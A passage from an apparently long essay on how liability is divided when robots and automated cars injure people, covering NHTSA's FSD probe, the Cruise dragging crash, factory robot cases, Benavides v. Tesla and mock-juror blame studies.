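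The upgraded investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this stage as the one that typically precedes a recall. NHTSA is now examining whether the system can detect that its view has deteriorated and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

If glare hides an obstacle until a car travelling at 70 mph is 60 metres away, the driver has less than two seconds to understand an alert, find the obstacle and brake. A useful system therefore has to respond to the glare before any obstacle appears.

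On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more evidence in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), including an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had announced in May 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from two models and would rely on cameras. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, gives 12 August as the deadline for Tesla's reply and says NHTSA is examining a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

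If the document shows that Tesla's engineers thought radar would prevent such crashes, it could help an injured person prove both that Tesla knew of the danger and that a safer design existed. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that readings from different sensors can conflict and that the resulting confusion is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. Whether that judgment was reasonable depends on test data, which the regulator has requested.

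The investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026, but the evidence for this is thin. It comes from *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an AI-written article that a Chinese motoring account, 试驾备忘录 (2026), published on 5 December. Nine crashes are little guide to the failure rate unless someone knows how far these cars drove in fog and glare, and Electrek reported that Tesla may be under-reporting crashes. Even after a recall, a plaintiff would have to prove that poor detection caused the crash in question, and Tesla could still argue that an attentive driver would have slowed down in the fog.

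### Storms, strangers and superseding causes

A manufacturer will struggle to show that ordinary surroundings were a superseding cause. Courts generally ask whether the kind of danger was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of events. A company that never tested its delivery robot on wet pavements would find it hard to argue that rain was unforeseeable. It would have a better argument if a crane collapsed and knocked the robot into the pedestrian. Later sections apply the same test to hackers and to wind and radio interference around drones.

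A manufacturer may also blame somebody's neglect. A unit that burned off pollutants exploded at an ethanol plant owned by Green Plains. The unit's manual suggested monthly checks of the nitrogen pressure in part of the hydraulic system, but Green Plains did not check it once in six years. The trial judge ruled that this neglect was a superseding cause and ended the case. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived Green Plains's claim about the unit's design, as Cozen O'Connor's *Eighth Circuit Reverses Summary Judgment for Manufacturer in Product Defect Claim* explains. Green Plains had pointed to an existing design that did not depend on hydraulic pressure, and the court held that a jury should decide whether the missed checks relieved the manufacturer of liability. Green Plains's claim about warnings failed because more warnings would not have changed anyone's behaviour.

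The reasoning in that case applies easily to robots, although the case did not involve one. If a robot's safety depends on someone cleaning its sensors every week, the manufacturer has to expect that some customers will forget. The manufacturer may also have to consider designing the robot so that it will not run with dirty sensors.

#### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) while she was trapped underneath.

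Cruise had a good case for blaming the human driver for the first part of this sequence, because that driver put the pedestrian in front of the robotaxi with almost no warning. If neither a careful driver nor a well-designed system could have stopped in time, Cruise's technology was not at fault for the first contact.

The dragging is different because a superseding cause has to come after the defendant's own wrong, and the human driver's collision came before the robotaxi moved off again. By then the woman was under the car, and the question was how a robotaxi should behave after it has hit someone. Cruise could foresee that its cars would sometimes hit people, whoever was to blame, and a car that stayed where it was would not have dragged her. Pulling over to clear traffic is normally sensible, but a machine in trouble first has to establish that moving is safe.

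The injuries do not divide neatly between the two stages of the accident. The woman may have suffered some harm in the first collision, some when the robotaxi struck her and more when it dragged her. Doctors might be able to separate burns and scrapes from a broken bone, but they could have difficulty determining how much each of two impacts contributed to a single injury.

Blaming the other driver also affected how Cruise described the crash. Lawyers Cruise hired to review its response found that managers had focused on correcting reports that the robotaxi had caused the crash. The company's early public statements emphasised the hit-and-run driver and left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise settled with the pedestrian in 2024, so no court decided how much of the harm to attribute to each car.

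### Alterations after delivery

The argument about alterations is strongest when a customer removes or bypasses a safety device. In an influential case that New York's highest court decided in 1980, an industrial moulding machine had injured a worker named Robinson after the machine's buyer cut a hole in its safety gate. According to Past Paper Hero's *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Div. of Package Mach. Co*, a student case summary, the manufacturer won even though its staff had seen other customers make the same change and an expert testified that cheap, safer designs were feasible.

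Under that rule, a manufacturer in New York courts is not liable if the product was later substantially altered and the accident would not have happened without the alteration. The rule is generous to manufacturers, since it protected Reed-Prentice even though the company knew what its customers were doing to its product. In 1998, in *Liriano v. Hobart*, the same court narrowed the rule's effect by allowing some claims that a manufacturer should have warned users about the danger of removing a safety guard.

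The facts favoured the manufacturers more clearly in *Jones v. W + M Automation, Inc* (2006), decided by New York's Appellate Division. A German company, W+M, had sold General Motors an overhead robotic loading system in 1986 for a car plant in Tonawanda, New York. A fence surrounded the system, and two gates had interlocks, which stop a machine when someone opens the gate. General Motors later installed a sliding gate without one. In 1995 Thomas Jones, a tool setter, entered the fenced area, presumably through that gate, and the machine's gripper arms pinned him by the head. Safety regulators fined General Motors for the gate and for letting employees work inside the fence while the system was running.

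Jones sued the companies that had designed, wired, programmed and sold the system. The court dismissed his claims against every manufacturer and supplier in the appeal. Their experts testified that the system was safe and matched General Motors' specifications until General Motors changed it. Jones's expert relied on industry standards that did not apply to the system. The suppliers of individual parts also had the defense that their parts were not defective.

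This seems a reasonable use of the defence, because W+M had provided the precaution that would have protected Jones and General Motors created a way around it. But General Motors was also his employer, so blaming it did little to help him recover more money.

### Factory robots and the employer's immunity

Workers' compensation pays an injured employee's medical bills and part of their lost wages, whether or not anyone was careless. In exchange, the employee usually gives up the right to sue the employer. Sommers Schwartz's *When Robots Kill Workers, Who's Held Accountable* (2017) explains that in Michigan and many other states, an employee can sue for more only by proving that the employer meant to cause the injury. In *Pixley v. Pro-Pak Industries, Inc* (2014), a worker lost in the Supreme Court of Ohio because he could not prove that his employer had deliberately removed or disabled safety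 equipment.

The injured worker therefore sues the manufacturer, the integrator and anyone else who helped build the line. Each of them can blame the employer, who controlled the site and is often not a party to the case. Some manufacturers bring the employer into the case. After a worker sued Hirano over a laminating machine, for example, Hirano filed a claim against her employer. The trial judge ruled for Hirano because it had not designed the machine, but the Eighth Circuit reversed in 2006. The next section explains how courts treat an absent employer's share of the fault.

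#### *Payne v. ABB*

The Eighth Circuit's *Payne v. ABB Flexible Automation, Inc* (1997) shows how a case can fail before a court has to decide whether the employer was to blame. Michael Payne operated an ABB robot that helped make aluminium wheels in Fayetteville, Arkansas. In September 1994 he told his co-workers to take a break and stayed in the robot's enclosure. One of them came back and found him pinned between the robot's gripper and a wheel, and he died two days later.

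Safety regulators cited Payne's employer, Superior Industries, for removing safety devices and letting employees into the danger area, but withdrew the citation when Superior agreed to fix the problems. An accident report blamed the accident mainly on Payne's inattention. He had not locked out the robot (shut off its power and secured it), and he had run it at full test speed although Superior's rules set a limit of 25%. ABB staff helped write the report, so it was not independent.

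Payne's estate offered no expert or witness testimony, only facts that ABB had admitted, including that the robot lacked a sensor to detect people entering its area and that programming errors could cause unexpected movements. The court held that these facts established only possible causes. The estate had to present evidence against the other plausible explanations but did not have any.

ABB won because nobody had proved that the robot was defective or that a defect killed Payne, not because the employer's conduct was a superseding cause. An expert might have shown that such sensors were common and cheap by 1994 and would have stopped the arm. The case therefore does not establish that a manufacturer escapes liability whenever an employer removes safety devices.

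#### The *Holbrook* litigation

Wanda Holbrook repaired robots at a Michigan factory that made trailer hitches. Prodomax, the integrator, had combined robots made by Fanuc into her automated line. Retractable walls divided the line into zones. To enter a zone safely, a worker pressed a button outside its door, which stopped the robots inside and raised the walls.

On 7 July 2015, a robot reached over a lowered wall, failed to pick up a misaligned hitch and got stuck. Holbrook needed to reach the zone on the other side and apparently climbed over the wall instead of walking round to the correct door, so the robots there still had power. After she moved the stuck robot, sensors seem to have wrongly registered an empty space. Another robot swung in with a new hitch and crushed her head.

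Holbrook's husband sued five companies in 2017, and Mitchell reported that they all blamed her. Butler Snow's *It Wasn't Me* (2019) and Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* report that one robotics company won an early dismissal by showing that it had made none of the machines involved. The defence was legitimate, but removing the company from the case still took more than two years.

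Her employer, Ventra, had stopped paying workers' compensation in April 2016, arguing that she had acted outside the scope of her job. Ventra later settled for $125,000. Flex-N-Gate, an affiliate that had ordered the line, then argued that if it was separate from Ventra, it was not responsible for Ventra's employees, and if the two were one company, it shared the employer's immunity from suit under workers' compensation law. In 2020, the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan rejected this argument, partly because Flex-N-Gate's own employees had apparently helped test and install the equipment. Flex-N-Gate left the case in 2021, after the judge dismissed the negligence claim and both sides agreed that it was neither a manufacturer nor a seller under Michigan's product liability law.

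The same ruling, *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (US District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2021), rejected Prodomax's main defence. Michigan law protects a manufacturer from liability for misuse "unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable". Holbrook's husband accepted that climbing the wall was misuse. But Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that the walls were there to stop people from doing that, and the lowered wall stood only 37 inches (94 cm) above a platform. The judge concluded that Prodomax had foreseen the misuse.

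Prodomax replied that nobody had reported any climbing, that no one would expect such a dangerous act, and that it could not design a product to stop every determined user. The judge said the last point belonged to a separate defence, which covers dangers that a manufacturer cannot remove without seriously reducing a product's usefulness.

This reasoning punishes a company only to a limited extent for installing a barrier, since the ruling took away a complete defence but did not find the line defective. The stronger evidence about design was that, within hours of the death, someone reprogrammed the line so that opening one door would shut down all the zones involved. That change was evidently possible, although it would stop more of the factory during each repair.

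One worker's apparent misuse can also be an employer's routine. *Lockout/Tagout*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, describes a case in which the agency found that an employee had entered a robot's cage without cutting off its energy, as the employer's practice allowed. While freeing a jammed arm, the employee triggered a sensor, and the robot struck the employee's arm and injected it with grease. An integrator that visits such a factory can learn how workers actually clear jams and design for that.

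### Robots on pavements and in homes

People in public places have not agreed to work near robots and have no training in how to avoid them. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (July 2026) reported Trudy Perez's suit against Starship Technologies. In the autumn of 2023, Perez, then 73, was working as a parking attendant at an Arizona State University garage in Tempe. According to her lawsuit, a Starship delivery robot crossed in front of her, then reversed as she walked behind it and knocked her down. The robot drove away and then reversed again, according to a police report.

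No court has tested these allegations. Starship could argue that she walked too close or that something in the garage confused the robot. Neither would be a strong defence based on the surroundings, because it is ordinary for people to walk behind a robot in a car park. Starship might have more success disputing the injury. The police officer recorded a cut on her arm, and doctors diagnosed a spinal fracture later, so she will need medical evidence that the fall caused the fracture. The robot's video, which Starship gave to the police, may settle how the fall happened.

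A lawyer told KYMA that Arizona requires a person to monitor these robots remotely and the company to carry at least $100,000 of insurance on each one. If Starship blames the garage, it could therefore face questions about what its own monitor saw. Other cases may involve more than one company. Cortright (2026) reports in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* that a New Jersey cyclist plans to sue both Uber and an autonomous vehicle company over a collision with a robot.

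In South Korea in February 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. Smart and colleagues use the accident to show how even a simple robot can surprise people. The robot presumably did not detect her hair as an obstacle, and she may have assumed it would avoid her. Smart and colleagues suggest that its designers may not have considered someone sleeping on a floor mat, a practice more common in Asia than in Europe or the Americas.

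That might explain the oversight, but it is a poor excuse for a company selling vacuum cleaners in South Korea. A few conversations with customers would have revealed that people sleep on the floor. It is harder to say what the company should have done. Hair is difficult to tell apart from the dirt the machine is supposed to collect, so a brush that stops when something pulls on it might have been more practical than a better obstacle sensor.

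### Whether foreseeability still sets a limit

As the vacuum cleaner example shows, whether a danger is foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes it. Few designers would predict that a robot would suck up a sleeping woman's hair, but most would predict that it would sometimes touch part of someone's body on the floor. The broader description therefore favours the injured person over the manufacturer.

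Smart and colleagues argue that fault-based law is hard to apply to unpredictable machines, since a company may not reasonably anticipate what its product will do. They find strict liability compelling in some settings. For courts that keep a fault rule, they propose asking whether developers, the businesses that adapt the technology and its users tested the system properly and told each other about its limits. For example, a developer may be unable to predict how a robot will behave in snow, but it can find out whether anyone has tested the robot in snow and share the answer.

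This shifts attention to decisions that a company can control. But better communication between a developer and a business customer could have done little for Perez and the sleeping woman unless it led someone to change the robot or restrict where it ran.

A manufacturer that promotes a machine as able to cope with varied surroundings should rarely avoid liability by arguing that the conditions were unforeseeable. A company that advertises a robot for city streets knows the robot will encounter rain, broken kerbs, children and badly parked bicycles. The company cannot list every combination, but it knows that unlisted ones will occur. If each new combination counted as unforeseeable, the manufacturer would profit from the machine's versatility while bystanders bore the losses when it failed to cope.

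A manufacturer is not liable for every foreseeable accident, because the injured person still has to prove a defect. The verdict for Daimler suggests that this requirement can protect a company even when everyone knows that pedestrians cross truck stops. Foreseeability would matter mainly for unusual events such as the collapsing crane, while most disputes about weather and roads would depend on the design.

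The environment defence is most persuasive when the manufacturer has guarded against the danger and someone else overrides the precaution. If the manufacturer sets the delivery robot not to drive in heavy rain, and the delivery company disables that setting to clear a backlog, the company made the decision that put the pedestrian at risk. Unlike Jones or Holbrook, the pedestrian can sue that company, because it is not the pedestrian's employer.

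## How fault is divided and what the injured person collects

A manufacturer that loses a case can still owe much less if the jury also blames someone else. In most American states, a jury that finds a delivery robot defective can also find that the delivery company was careless and that the injured pedestrian stepped out without looking. The jury then assigns each party a percentage of the fault. Those percentages determine how much each defendant owes and sometimes whether the pedestrian collects anything.

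### Several liability and joint liability

If the loss is D and a defendant's share of the fault is f, that defendant pays only D × f under several liability. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect D × (1 − v) from any one liable defendant, where v is the injured person's own share of the fault. The injured person cannot collect the same money twice, and a defendant that pays more than its share can usually seek contribution from the others.

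Suppose the pedestrian in the robot accident loses $100,000. The jury assigns 20% of the fault to the manufacturer, 30% to the delivery company that operated the robot, 25% to the city for its broken kerb and 25% to the pedestrian. The city is immune from suit, as public bodies sometimes are. Under several liability, the pedestrian collects $20,000 from the manufacturer and $30,000 from the operator, for a total of $50,000. Under joint and several liability, the pedestrian can collect up to $75,000 from either company, if state law makes the companies responsible for the city's share.

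The difference is the city's $25,000. Where American law reallocates a share that nobody can collect, it usually does so in proportion to the remaining parties' fault, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the rules before testing them on mock jurors. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a California case from 1983, two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up with 20% and 80% of the bill. In *Ambriz v. Kress*, decided in the same state that year, the plaintiff was partly at fault and had to absorb part of an insolvent defendant's share as well. Applied to the robot accident, the three approaches give these results:

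| Treatment of the city's 25% | Manufacturer finally pays | Operator finally pays | Pedestrian collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it over (several liability) | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Everyone else at fault shares it, including the pedestrian | $26,667 | $40,000 | $66,667 |
| The two companies share it | $30,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 |

The last line assumes that both companies can pay. If the operator is bankrupt, the pedestrian gets only $20,000 under several liability but can still collect $75,000 from the manufacturer under joint and several liability. The rule therefore determines whether the pedestrian or the manufacturer bears the risk that the operator can't pay.

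That can be harsh on a company with a small share. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a defendant with 1% of the fault owes $99,000 of a $100,000 loss because the injured person can choose to collect from it instead of a poorer defendant with 98%. Some states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to a defendant whose share passes a threshold, often 50% or 51%. Nobody in the robot accident reaches that level, so the pedestrian would again collect $50,000. Each party a manufacturer adds to the list makes it less likely that any of them will pass the threshold.

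Assigning a separate share of fault to a human supervisor may not reduce the employer's liability, because courts generally treat an employee's fault as the employer's. In Pennsylvania, a defendant with at least 60% of the fault can be liable for the whole award. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two together, and the resulting 64% made the employer liable for the whole award.

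These rules also affect whom a manufacturer will prefer to blame. On a $100,000 loss under several liability, each percentage point of fault it shifts to anyone else saves it $1,000. Under joint and several liability, shifting a point to an immune city may save it little, because the pedestrian can still demand that money from the manufacturer. Shifting a point to the pedestrian reduces the total owed. Joint and several liability, which protects injured people from insolvent defendants, therefore gives defendants a stronger reason to blame the injured person.

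Juries generally divide fault among people and organisations, not natural causes such as rain. A defendant who blames the rain can therefore shift a share of the fault only if someone else should have kept the robot indoors. Otherwise, the argument helps the defendant only if it defeats the claim entirely.

### When the injured person's own share ends the claim

In the robot accident, the pedestrian's 25% costs $25,000. In some states it would cost everything. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which a few states such as Maryland and Virginia keep, any fault by the injured person defeats a negligence claim. Pure comparative fault has no such cut-off. Most states have settled on something in between, with a bar at 50% or 51%. On a $100,000 loss with solvent defendants, the injured person collects:

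| Rule | 25% at fault | 50% at fault | 51% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $75,000 | $50,000 | $49,000 |
| 50% bar | $75,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 51% bar | $75,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Some states soften these rules for product liability claims. Where they apply, they make the human-in-the-loop defence far more powerful against an injured supervisor than against an injured bystander. A driver who is two-thirds at fault for a crash in a partly automated car collects a third of the loss under pure comparative fault and nothing under either bar. The rules do not reduce what a blameless passer-by hurt in the same crash collects.

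### Absent employers

Factory accidents raise the same problem as cases in which a city is immune from suit, because the employer is usually immune too. States differ on whether a jury may assign fault to an employer that is not a defendant.

Suppose a robot injures a worker, who has $100,000 in losses that workers' compensation doesn't cover. The employer is 60% at fault for disabling a gate, and the robot's manufacturer and the worker are each 20% at fault. If the jury may count the employer's share, the manufacturer pays $20,000 under several liability. If the jury must leave the employer out and keeps the other two shares in proportion, each becomes 50%, and the manufacturer pays $50,000.

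Leaving the employer out when dividing fault usually helps the worker, but in a state with a 50% bar it might raise the worker's percentage enough that the worker collects nothing. A jury might avoid that by assigning different percentages, and a state might measure the bar in some other way.

Neither method is obviously fair. The employer is immune from suit, so its share of the loss has to fall on either the worker or the manufacturer. The worker bears that share if the employer is counted when fault is divided. If the employer is left out, the manufacturer pays for harm caused by a gate that someone else disabled.

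### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The most valuable use of these percentages so far came in a case that Tesla lost. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot near his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph (100 km/h). He dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

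The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian. It did not sound an alarm or brake, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 46 metres away.

#### Tesla's case against the driver

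Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, for summary judgment, a ruling before trial that no reasonable jury could find against it. Its main argument was that McGee alone caused the crash, and his own statements gave it plenty of support. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down for his phone. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), about 11 seconds away at his speed. He also knew that the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for stopping at signs.

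The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, and that McGee was better placed than Tesla to do so in the last five seconds. One of them, Mary Cummings, accepted that it would be speculation to say whether McGee would have been using his phone in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without automation.

Tesla also said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented this collision. Its expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo. The judge excluded tests in which the cars approached the back of a target at 25 mph in daylight, because those tests had little in common with a night-time crash at 62 mph into the side of a vehicle. She let the jury hear about the tests at night and at high speed.

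#### Why the judge sent the case to a jury

The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had encouraged this kind of inattention and had seen it in McGee. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car locked him out of Autopilot for not paying attention. He often got around the lockout by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. On the day of the crash he had received one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another.

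They also relied on Tesla's own stated limits. The owner's manual said the steering function was for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, yet Tesla let drivers turn it on on a two-lane country road. Cadillac's Super Cruise system already worked only on the roads it was designed for. The plaintiffs' other main expert, Alan Moore, proposed blocking Autopilot's steering for a week after three forced disengagements, which would have significantly restricted a driver with 23 strikeouts.

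Judge Bloom rejected the claim that McGee was the sole cause. She explained that an injury can have more than one legal cause, and that a legal cause need not be the main one. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and the experts had tied his complacency to the design. A jury could therefore find that he would probably have paid more attention with a better system. She accepted that no design change could guarantee he would have left the phone alone, but the plaintiffs did not have to prove with certainty that he would have.

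McGee's admitted carelessness could therefore reduce Tesla's share of the fault, but it did not end the case.

The judge granted part of Tesla's request, dismissing the claims that the car had a manufacturing defect and that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what the car could do. The misrepresentation claim failed because the plaintiffs had not relied on anything Tesla said. The claims about design and warnings went to trial.

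#### The verdict and the sums

On 1 August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% to blame, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). It put the other 67% on McGee, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* describes the verdict as the first to find Autopilot defective and gives the total as $329 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Punitive damages punish a defendant and deter others, and are added to compensatory damages, which make up for the loss.

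Subtracting the punitive award leaves about $129 million in compensation. Tesla owed a third of that:

| | Full compensation | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | about $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | about $129 million | about $42.6 million |

Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports the figures for Tesla's share, from which Angulo's full award can be calculated. Adding the $200 million to Tesla's share gives the $243 million in the headlines.

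Assigning 67% of the fault to McGee reduced what Tesla owed by about $86 million. The plaintiffs had already settled with McGee, so they could not recover the rest from him. Unless his settlement was enormous, the family and Angulo have lost most of that $86 million. The punitive award more than makes up the difference, but without it the plaintiffs, who did nothing wrong, would collect a third of their losses from Tesla plus whatever McGee paid.

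Tesla reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial. If it gets the punitive damages thrown out and the rest of the verdict stands, it will pay less than that, excluding interest and legal fees.

#### The argument over the appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. In its motion, Tesla (2025) repeated that McGee was the only cause and that the car was not defective. It said the judge should not have let the jury hear about Elon Musk's statements, other accidents, or Tesla's handling of data, a dispute the next section covers. It also argued that the compensation was excessive and should be no more than $69 million before the division of fault. That limit would have reduced Tesla's share to about $23 million.

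In February 2026 the judge upheld the $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

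Business groups made the broader case against the verdict in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They focus on three technologies that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The groups argue that none was standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. They say braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for nonexistent hazards and cause rear-end collisions. They also argue that if offering one safety feature can make a company liable for leaving out another, the company may offer neither.

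The point about phantom braking is a good one, because an emergency braking system that reacts to every parked car would be dangerous. But it is a much weaker defense of the missing road restriction. Florida law judges a design by the technical knowledge of the time, and Cadillac's system is evidence that this restriction was feasible, even if few companies had adopted it. The groups also write that McGee "overrode every safety feature". In the trial court, however, both sides agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree as the car approached the junction. They disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled its speed control and emergency braking.

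Causation is the more difficult issue for the plaintiffs. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee would have been steering by hand, and he might still have reached for his phone. The plaintiffs argued in the trial court that people take such risks more readily when they think the car will make up for their inattention. That is plausible and fits the research on automation complacency, but Cummings had no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers.

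The punitive damages look more likely to be overturned than the finding of liability. Florida law allows them only for something close to a reckless disregard for human life. Earlier in 2025, in *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court refused to allow a claim for punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, because Tesla's features were state of the art and met industry standards. Judge Bloom distinguished that case because the evidence before her suggested that Tesla knew of the danger after the NTSB warned it, that another manufacturer had avoided the danger, and that Tesla could have done so too.

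Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) quotes Jay DeSanto, a lawyer for a group that supports Tesla's appeal, as arguing that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That does not quite follow, because punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved. A company can be one-third at fault through recklessness while a driver is two-thirds at fault through momentary carelessness. The size of the award is easier to attack, since it is nearly five times the compensation Tesla owes.

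The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla has argued for the same cap under Florida law and for a stricter one, equal to the compensation itself, under the US Constitution. The possible results differ widely:

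| If liability stands and punitive damages are | Tesla pays in total |
|---|---|
| $200 million, as the jury decided | about $243 million |
| Three times its compensatory share | about $170 million |
| Equal to its compensatory share | about $85 million |
| Zero | about $43 million |

The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

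### Tesla's other cases

Tesla has also persuaded juries that the driver was to blame. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the jury decided that Tesla bore no responsibility. The driver had been drinking and had contributed to the crash for which he sought damages. *Benavides*, which Tesla lost, was the first of these trials in which the victim was a third party. Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a parked car. Two verdicts cannot establish a pattern, but the difference suggests that blaming the driver works better when the driver or the driver's family is seeking damages.

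Since the verdict, Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a February 2023 crash on a motorway in Contra Costa County, California. A Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked across a lane to protect the scene of an earlier accident. The driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, died, and his brother Caleb suffered serious injuries. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese report, puts the car's speed at about 70 mph (113 km/h).

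The judge in that case had ruled in May 2025 that the name "Autopilot" could mislead buyers and that the plaintiffs could pursue a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation. That claim would have put years of Musk's promises before a jury. 凤凰网 attributes the settlement to this ruling. This is reasonable speculation, but the *Benavides* verdict had also shown Tesla what a jury might do. The title of Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) also points to the suit's potential cost. Tesla had settled another suit in June 2026, over a pedestrian killed in a crash involving its Full Self-Driving system.

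The terms of the September settlement are confidential. A settlement like this may pay an injured person well, and sooner than a trial and an appeal would. But nobody outside the case learns how much the driver's fault reduced the payment, so the few cases that reach a verdict strongly influence what both sides expect in other cases.

### Whom people blame when a human and a machine both err

The jury may have assigned McGee 67% of the fault because the evidence against him was strong, or because people tend to blame the nearest human, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict. A single verdict can't show which explanation is right, but researchers can separate them in experiments by keeping the mistake the same and changing only who makes it.

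*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) used short stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. When a human and a machine shared control of the car, one was the main driver and the other could override it. In some stories the human was the main driver, and in others the machine drove while the human was meant to supervise, as with Autopilot. Participants rated how much each driver deserved blame and how far each had caused the death. The ratings for the machine combined those for the car and for the company behind it.

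In one set of stories, only the second driver erred, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the main driver would have avoided. Participants blamed the second driver, and whether that driver was a person or a machine made no significant difference. In the other set, both drivers were at fault, the main driver for heading towards the pedestrian and the second for failing to step in. Participants in these stories blamed the human more than the machine, by roughly 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second.

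The comparison between different kinds of car is the most useful for manufacturers and their opponents, because participants blamed a machine less for the same driving error when a human had failed to intervene. The machine's average blame rating was 68 when a second machine failed to intervene and 57 when a human did. A fully autonomous car scored 76 for an error that earned it only 60 when a human was supervising. Participants did not think the machine less competent than the human, so lower expectations do not seem to explain the result.

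Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might under-react to faulty automation in shared-control cars, and that national regulation might be needed to make up for it. But in a third study, the difference between human and machine disappeared when the driver had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The participants also read brief stories, without lawyers, internal company documents or discussion with other jurors. A jury that hears about 23 strikeouts may judge the manufacturer differently.

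The results are also old. Few people had ridden in an automated car in 2018, and later findings are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Franklin and others in which people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation tested. In another experiment, people blamed a person, a group and a robot controlled by AI to a fairly similar degree. In a study by Lima and others, people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. This suggests that people can blame a human and still want a company to pay, although under a system of percentages jurors must trade one off against the other.

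#### Where the machine's share goes

A court cannot assign fault to a robot, because a robot is not a legal person and has no money. Jurors may blame the robot anyway, and must then assign that blame elsewhere. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported a preregistered experiment on where jurors assign it. They gave 199 Americans, recruited online as mock jurors, two of four cases each: a faked kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. All four cases involve generative AI, which produces content such as text or cloned voices, and none involves a robot or a car.

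The mock jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three. Of the 190 participants who passed an attention check in both cases, 69 (36%) had blamed the AI in at least one case.

How often that blame moved to the victim or the user depends on what one thinks should have happened to it. Three participants started with the same division, and their second answers illustrate the problem:

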